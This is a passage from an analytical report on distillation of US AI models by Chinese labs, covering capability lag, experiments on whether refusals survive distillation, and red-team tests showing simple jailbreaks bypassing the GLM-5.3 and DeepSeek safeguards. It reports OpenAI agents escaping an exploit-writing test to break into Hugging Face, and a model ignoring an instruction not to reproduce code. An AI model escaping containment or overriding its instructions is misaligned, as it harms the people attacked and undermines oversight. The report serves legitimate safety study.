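Lambert's view is more mixed. He thinks distillation can give large gains when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, but that it matters less overall as reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. He also sees a benefit for companies that cannot buy enough chips, because paying for a rival's model lets them rent computing power they could not otherwise get.

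Part of this disagreement is about what "gain" means. Copied answers may have contributed a lot to a model even if its developer could have replaced them with more money and a few more months of work. The agencies' word "core" suggests that the companies would struggle without copied answers, and a count of exchanges cannot establish that.

The heaviest copiers do not appear to have the best models, although one would expect them to if copying largely determined a follower's success. DeepSeek's February count was about 1% of MiniMax's, yet the UK AI Security Institute chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as two open-weight models that might lead in cyber capability. Alibaba sent about eight times as many exchanges per day as Z.ai during the periods that Anthropic measured, but US government testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.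 This is a weak test because Z.ai also copied from OpenAI, according to the agencies, and some of the exchanges came too late to affect the models that testers examined.

### What happened when defences improved

A better test is what happens when copying gets harder. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, predicted that abilities built on distillation might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The first sign that he might be right came in November.

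*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is the most direct public evidence that a follower depended on copying, but it comes from a single anonymous source, and a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters could be late for many other reasons.

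The same article describes a new US rule on computing power, whose effects could easily be confused with those of the safeguards. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have faced licensing requirements for large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot's warning that the interval between its major releases might grow from six months to a year or more also concerns computing power, so it is not evidence of how much Moonshot relies on distillation.

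Z.ai kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5, and claimed that a new design let it match much larger ones. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also seen Z.ai's staff turn to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model when Fable's safeguards blocked their attempts to copy cyber skills. So far, the evidence supports a delay of a month or more for one model, at a company that had other ways to make progress.

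### How far behind the followers are

Testers measure a follower's lag by finding the earlier frontier model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI did this for cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran longer tests in which a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

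The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered mathematics, science and software as well in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Tester and subject | Follower's model | Similar frontier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
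| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The British institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. However, it cautioned that these results do not show whether followers will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

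The next test suggested that they had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the program 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessment does not estimate the lag in months from these results.

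The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes the cyber results as support for the distillation allegations, but they are equally consistent with a shortage of computing power. The strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview, was not publicly available, and Anthropic reports no attempts to distil it, so a follower would not have had its outputs to train on, however much it copied from other models.

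Estimates from broader measures vary. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the frontier's pace since late 2024 of about 14 points a year. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, gives one reason such estimates differ, which is that the frontier advances in jumps as new models are released. An analyst can measure from the frontier model just above the follower, from the one just below it, or from a smooth line drawn through all the frontier models.

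Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. SCSP reads the gap from Epoch AI's chart as about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 appeared in January 2025, and 9 points that November. DeepSeek came closest before most of the models it allegedly distilled existed, and the gap then widened while more companies took up distillation, according to the agencies. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, a difference of about four months at the average pace. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

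Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, concluding that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. A percentage lead does not translate directly into time, and when models score close to the maximum on a test, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability.

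Followers are probably further behind on unfamiliar work than their published scores suggest. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

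A follower can lag by many months on average and still have a dangerous ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

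## Do safeguards pass to a copied model along with its capabilities?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI labs, says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any, of the safety training" of their source models. It cites no experiment to support this claim. Academic researchers have run several experiments, mostly on small models, with more mixed results.

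### What a leader's answers can carry

A follower sees only the text that the leader's service returns, and most safeguards are not in that text.

| Safeguard | Can a follower copy it from the leader's answers? |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partly, if the answers include refusals and the follower trains on them |
| Input and output filters | No, they are separate programs on the leader's servers |
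| Account monitoring | No, it depends on the leader's records of its customers |
| Restricted access | No, it is a rule about who may use the leader's service |
| Testing before release | No, the results describe the leader's model and not the copy |

Filters affect what the follower collects. If a filter blocks the answer to a dangerous question, the follower has one fewer dangerous example to train on, but a missing answer does not teach the student model to decline. If the service returns a standard notice instead, the follower could keep it as training data. The student might then learn to write similar notices, but it would not acquire the filter itself.

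Refusals may also be scarce in the follower's data. A follower that wants programming skills will mostly ask the leader's model programming questions, and the model will refuse few of them. The follower has a reason to delete any refusals it does get, since they contain no useful code.

A follower may choose as its student an open chat model that another developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation can then weaken the student's tendency to refuse, as well as fail to pass on the teacher's. Many of the experiments measure this weakening.

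### How ordinary training data weakens refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from larger models in the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 everyday instructions as training data. They then sent the distilled models harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

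The researchers trained each student both with and without a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They tested every student with the template because chatbots normally use one. The table gives the test on which each student deteriorated most.

| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|
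| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Changes were smaller on other tests. On AdvBench, for example, the Llama student's rate rose from 3.0% to 5.0%. Leaving out the template partly protected refusals, but the students also improved less at following instructions.

Further training on ordinary tasks can weaken refusals by itself, and distillation sometimes weakens them more. When the researchers fine-tuned the Gemma student on the same instructions without a teacher, its rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly more than with distillation. After the same training, the Llama student's rate on HarmBench rose to 22.5%, much less than with distillation.

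In July 2026, CTGT used DeepSeek's V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the largest student in any of these experiments. According to a blog post by Penligent, a security vendor, the student got better at finance, but CTGT found no statistically significant transfer of DeepSeek's selective way of answering sensitive questions. This account is second-hand, and selective answering is not necessarily a safeguard, but the result suggests that a large student can also learn a skill without the teacher's other behaviors.

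Training on reasoning traces has uneven effects. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models. They grouped the reasoning models by how their developers had trained them:

| Average result | Chat models | Distilled | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
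| Toxicity of answers | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |

The distilled models were better than the chat models at protecting personal data. When a prompt included examples that encouraged revealing such data, the distilled models revealed it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. But they were much worse at resisting harmful requests, with a safety score of 20% compared with the chat models' 80%. They refused far more harmless moral questions and far fewer dangerous requests, so counting refusals would be a poor way to measure their safety.

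The groups overlap. The "fine-tuned" group includes s1.1, which is also a distilled model in the usual sense because its developers trained it on traces from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek made its own 1.5-billion-parameter student from a mathematics base model, not the chat model it is compared with, so some of the difference in caution may have existed before distillation.

### Skill without the teacher's restraint

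A student model can fail to learn restraint even when nearly all of its teacher's answers show it. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires recognising a real difference between them, and to explain their judgement. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but a company may not consider ethnicity when hiring a programmer. The teacher, a DeepSeek model instructed to avoid harmful content, wrote explanations for 4,800 training examples.

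After distillation, the accuracy of the main student, Llama-3-8B, rose from 39% to about 68%, but its explanations became more harmful on 435 of the 1,624 test questions (26.8%). In the diocese example, the student gave the right verdict but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. More often, it failed to point out a harmful assumption that it had identified before distillation. The teacher's explanations had the same kinds of problem on only 2.0% of questions, so the student had not copied most of these problems from the teacher.

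The DeepSeek model that confirmed these cases had also been the teacher, which could have biased it against the student. Human raters substantially agreed with its judgements on a sample of 200.

Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 cases and trained the student further. The number of cases fell to 119, and accuracy held steady. However, the repair examples appear to have come from the test questions themselves, so the repair would probably work less well on new ones. On 280 separate questions, the repaired student dealt properly with harmful premises 90.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the original model.

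### Teaching refusals on purpose

A follower that deliberately copies a leader's refusals can make its own model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all designed to draw out harmful answers. They trained three open models on its replies, then tested them on 3,150 different prompts. O1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

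| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the replies made every student less safe, although the change for Llama was small enough to be chance. In about a third of the replies, o1-mini carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, without giving harmful help, rather than simply refusing. The researchers suspect that the students learned to engage with such subjects but not where to stop. When these replies were removed from the data, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma lost less of its safety. Every student still scored about 4 to 9 percentage points lower on school-level mathematics than before training.

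Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, also found that the choice of data matters. They compared SafeChain and STAR-1, two sets of safe answers and reasoning written by larger teacher models. STAR-1's creators kept only the best 1,000 examples.

Lee, Park and colleagues also tried having the student write its own refusals. They showed it harmful requests with a note saying that it should refuse, kept the answers that a separate safety model approved, and trained the student to give those answers without the note. They included its ordinary answers to harmless requests in the training data to preserve its other abilities. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

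| Safety training data | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| SafeChain | 47.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| STAR-1 | 37.4% | 7.7% | 65.0% |
| The student's own answers | 28.7% | 9.6% | 64.4% |

The STAR-1 result is good evidence that a teacher's caution can pass to a student without weakening the student's reasoning. But the student also became somewhat overcautious, refusing 10.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 1.2%. When it trained on its own answers instead, it refused 2.0%.

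A more capable teacher model does not necessarily produce a safer student model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that the safety gap between teacher and student did not vary simply with the teacher's size or ability.

Restoring refusals can also take little data. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 harmful prompts. It trained a model to match a copy of itself whose internal activity had been shifted towards refusing, and only on 50 tokens associated with refusals. The average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no loss of general ability, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. These models were already fairly safe, so the experiment does not establish that 100 prompts could repair a badly damaged one.

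### Habits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's habits from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

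If number lists can carry a fondness for cats, harmless answers might carry a willingness to help with crimes. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested this by weakening the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter teachers to different degrees. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained students from the same family on the answers. They measured how much of the teacher's loss of safety reached the student:

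$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's attack success rate} - \text{rate for a student of the intact teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate} - \text{intact teacher's rate}}$$

The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% when intact. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the intact teacher. Student compliance therefore rose by 54 percentage points, which is 0.61 times the 88-point rise in teacher compliance. Llama students' compliance stayed low until their teacher was severely compromised. It was 5% when the teacher complied with 45% of requests and 25% when the teacher complied with 94%.

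Unlike the students in Budathoki and colleagues' study, the students of the intact teachers stayed almost as safe as their teachers. One possible reason is that the answers these students trained on resembled what they would have written anyway, so training changed them little.

Software agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can acquire harmful habits in a similar way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as producing reports. They threw away every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained a student model on the rest. Given an ambiguous task, such as handling a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials on average, compared with 1.2% for the same model without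 this training. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, which gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Some of this effect came from the format of the training data, which taught students to act immediately. To separate the effect of the format from that of the teacher's preferences, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on similar plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. They put both students in a simulated environment where they could investigate before acting. The first student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of sessions, and the control student did so in 11.2%. When the instructions explicitly forbade deletion, students nearly always obeyed.

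Students also became more cautious when their teacher preferred reversible actions. When a task required deletion, they still chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But their training data included visible examples of such actions, so this may have been ordinary imitation.

Hidden transfer may matter little for commercial followers. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights and occurred only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the same instructions as in training, but only 12.9% with none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

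König's and Dang's teams both used LoRA, and neither reports a test with full fine-tuning. The effect also appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model, and a follower copying a closed model does not normally have that model's base. When Dang and colleagues distilled from Llama to Qwen, destructive choices rose by 9.3 percentage points on average but fell in one of the three runs. A leader therefore cannot count on its model's good habits passing to a rival's model through answers about other subjects.

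The damage to refusals does not depend on LoRA in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their Gemma test with full fine-tuning, unsafe answers still rose from 5.0% to 19.8%.

### Knowledge that the teacher withholds

A student can also lack an ability that its teacher has been trained to suppress. Developers sometimes use a technique called unlearning to suppress a dangerous ability, but a little further training usually brings the ability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation could make the suppression last. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and distilled it into a student with random initial weights. The student learned English but not Korean. When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than its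 teacher, and in some tests about as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they suppressed a teacher's multiplication and division but left its addition and subtraction intact.

The result depended on the student model being trained from scratch. In a related test, the researchers took a model that already knew Korean and trained it to match the outputs of one that did not. The first model's outputs became almost identical to the second's, but it quickly recovered its Korean.

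Most followers are closer to the second case, because they distil into models that have already been trained on much of the web and may have learned the dangerous material there. A leader's model that has only been trained to refuse questions on a subject still contains the knowledge, and may reveal parts of it in other answers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that general scientific reasoning, which a follower can copy through harmless questions, may be useful for work on dangerous weapons.

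### What the experiments imply for commercial models

Copied models always lose the original's filters, monitoring and access limits, but STAR-1 shows that refusals can pass to a student model. The evidence best supports the claim that refusals are usually lost when a follower trains on ordinary answers and does nothing else to keep them, although how much is lost varies widely between models and tests. Followers who try to keep refusals also have to test the finished model, because Zhang and colleagues set out to make their students safer and at first made them less safe.

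These losses occurred without anyone trying to remove a safeguard, so weak refusals in a follower's model are poor evidence for Kratsios's charge that foreign developers deliberately strip out protections.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest followers. Most of the students had fewer than 15 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Even the larger students that Zhang and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers. The share rose by 0.9 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 6.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 8.4 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

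Most of the experiments that found damage to safeguards also stopped after distillation. A commercial developer can add its own safety training afterwards, so its finished model may refuse harmful requests much more reliably than these student models did.

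## What safeguards have followers put on their own models?

The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai at first withheld the model's weights on safety grounds and described several layers of protection, then let anyone download the weights. Government institutes, a competitor and a private security firm have since tested the model. Testers have also examined older models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

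### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become so good at hacking. The company had trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at writing exploits (working attacks that take advantage of a flaw). Z.ai had not intended so large an improvement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

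Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Independent results make the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 believable. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's own figure. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

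Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai gave a small group of partners access to its model first. It planned to release the weights to the public about two weeks later, after completing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It wanted these safeguards to allow legitimate work, such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

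Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that this was, as far as Wagner knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Wagner took it as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under a new licence. Its previous model had a standard licence with almost no conditions. People may still run the model, alter it and use it commercially. Only organisations with an annual turnover above $10 billion must undergo a security review if they want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The review therefore applies to a few very large cloud companies, which probably have the most security staff already. It exempts smaller hosts and private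 users, and criminals would ignore the licence. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This finding concerns the model's capabilities and doesn't show how well its safeguards work.

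Anthropic tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

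Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments consider GLM-5.3 unsafe. It also chose the attacks and has been able to strengthen Claude against attacks it knows about. The comparison with Claude therefore deserves more doubt than the finding about GLM-5.3. Even if Anthropic had overstated the success rate by half, a large share of attacks would still succeed.

Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Oddly, this gap is smaller than the one in Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, although the tests differ and the versions of Mythos may too.

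Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. A business that uses the model therefore cannot rely on written instructions alone to keep it within limits.

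### Tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi and DeepSeek

In July 2026 CAISI called the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2 "mixed", and its detailed results explain why:

| What CAISI measured | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Refusal of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised cyber purpose | Refused most, including when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat refusals) |
| Refusal during 10 long exploit-writing tasks | Never refused |
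| Willingness to answer sensitive biology questions | Answered more often, and in more detail, than American models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, document or calendar entry that the model reads | No publicly known attack succeeded; new attacks had more success than against American closed models, but less than against other open-weight models |

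The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse openly malicious requests, but not to refuse the same work when the request isn't openly malicious.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a worse result from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (knowledge that could be used for medicine or a weapon). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two sets of cyber results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, included no stated criminal purpose.

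UK AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), but UK AISI could still test it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. The institutes designed these tests to measure ability, so they provide little evidence of how the models would respond to someone who openly admitted to planning a crime.

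In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, run on the company's own service, blocked every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but failed in 98% to 100% of cases under adversarial testing. DeepSeek could truthfully advertise a perfect refusal rate on direct requests, so a follower's own refusal figures mean little unless someone has tried hard to get past the model's safeguards.

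### How open weights change the question

Z.ai can repair a gap in its online service's filters for every customer at once. But if someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately, their requests never reach Z.ai, and only the refusal training still applies. UK AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. CAISI tested only what prompts could achieve, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

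Other companies can host an open-weight model and add their own filters, but an attacker can look for a host that has none. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 privately at 217 GB and calls the hardware barrier brutal. This rules out an ordinary laptop, but an organised group could buy or rent suitable machines.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours in June 2026, during a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline for longer. Z.ai could have withdrawn its GLM-5.3 service after Anthropic published its findings in September, but the copies on other people's machines would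 have kept working.

Many users see this permanence as an advantage. UK AISI notes that nobody can change or discontinue a model that a customer has downloaded. Anthropic's customers lacked this protection in June, when they lost two models because of a dispute they had no part in. Customers who download a model can also keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and do safety research that requires access to the weights.

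Developers outside China cannot recall open-weight models after release either. This applies to Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's open-weight models as much as to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But the testers mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of open release from differences between the companies. Running the same tests on Ergo would help separate the two.

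### Defenders' gains and the leaders' own failures

Weak refusals can be useful to defenders, because security teams often write exploits to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, said that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into its systems. The agents had escaped from a test of their ability to write exploits. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping.

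This incident counts against the leaders because OpenAI failed to contain its own agents, and the leaders' safeguards then hindered the company those agents had attacked. Anthropic says it does not want to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. It trains the model's filters to sort requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign, so that defenders can still scan their own code. These filters will sometimes stop legitimate work or let an attack through, but Anthropic can adjust them after each mistake.

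Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. When it announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects' code. These figures are Z.ai's own, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, but a cheap scanner could be valuable to a project with no security budget. Companies can also scan their code for less with GLM-5.3 than with the leading closed models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a republished WIRED article.

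Attackers can use open models too. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

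The leaders' models also give unsafe answers in ordinary tests. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, gives average safe rates on standard benchmarks of 91.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 88.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so roughly one result in ten was unsafe. These figures are not comparable with those from the cyber tests above.

### Free-riding, open release or different priorities?

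Z.ai put safeguards on GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights to work on them, but Anthropic's tests suggest that they were easy to defeat. It is unclear how much of the model's dangerous ability came from copying. Z.ai told Reuters that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its cyber skills from more reinforcement learning and other post-training, but Anthropic alleges that Z.ai's staff tried to copy cyber skills from Claude. If Z.ai's account is right, the danger that GLM-5.3 poses to the public came from Z.ai's own research, and "free-riding" is the wrong name for the problem.

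Nobody can impose filters on downloaded copies of an openly released model or recall them. But open release does not explain why the models themselves refuse so little, or excuse V4-Pro's failures on DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek was free to add filters. It may, however, give developers less reason to train models to refuse thoroughly, if users can easily remove that training.

Z.ai's emphasis on defence could explain some of the permissiveness, because it is hard to stop a model that helps defenders write exploits from also helping attackers. But this explanation applies only to cybersecurity, and GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

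Another possible explanation for GLM-5.2's results is that its developer invested in safety only where customers would notice, whether or not it copied anything from a rival. The model did best at resisting hijacking, which mainly protects the customer using it. It did worse at refusing to write exploits or answer sensitive biology questions, where the likely victims are strangers. These results come from only one model, though, and American closed models did better than GLM-5.2 on hijacking too.

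CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Testing that service alongside the downloaded weights would help show why the model's safeguards are weak. If the service blocked most of the attacks that work on a downloaded copy, open release would explain much of the weakness. If it failed as DeepSeek's did, the more likely causes would be Z.ai's priorities, its budget or a lack of expertise.

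## What do safeguards cost, and does skipping them make a model cheaper?

A tight budget can explain weak safeguards at a company like Z.ai only if good ones cost enough to notice. Safeguards use computing power on every request. They also need staff, tests and paperwork, which cost about the same however much the developer sells. They turn away some legitimate customers and can delay a release.

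Most available figures come from Anthropic, which wants governments to think its safeguards are strong and investors to think they are affordable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

### Computing power for each request

Anthropic began by filtering questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with two small models, one that checked the user's request and one that checked Claude's answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the main model.

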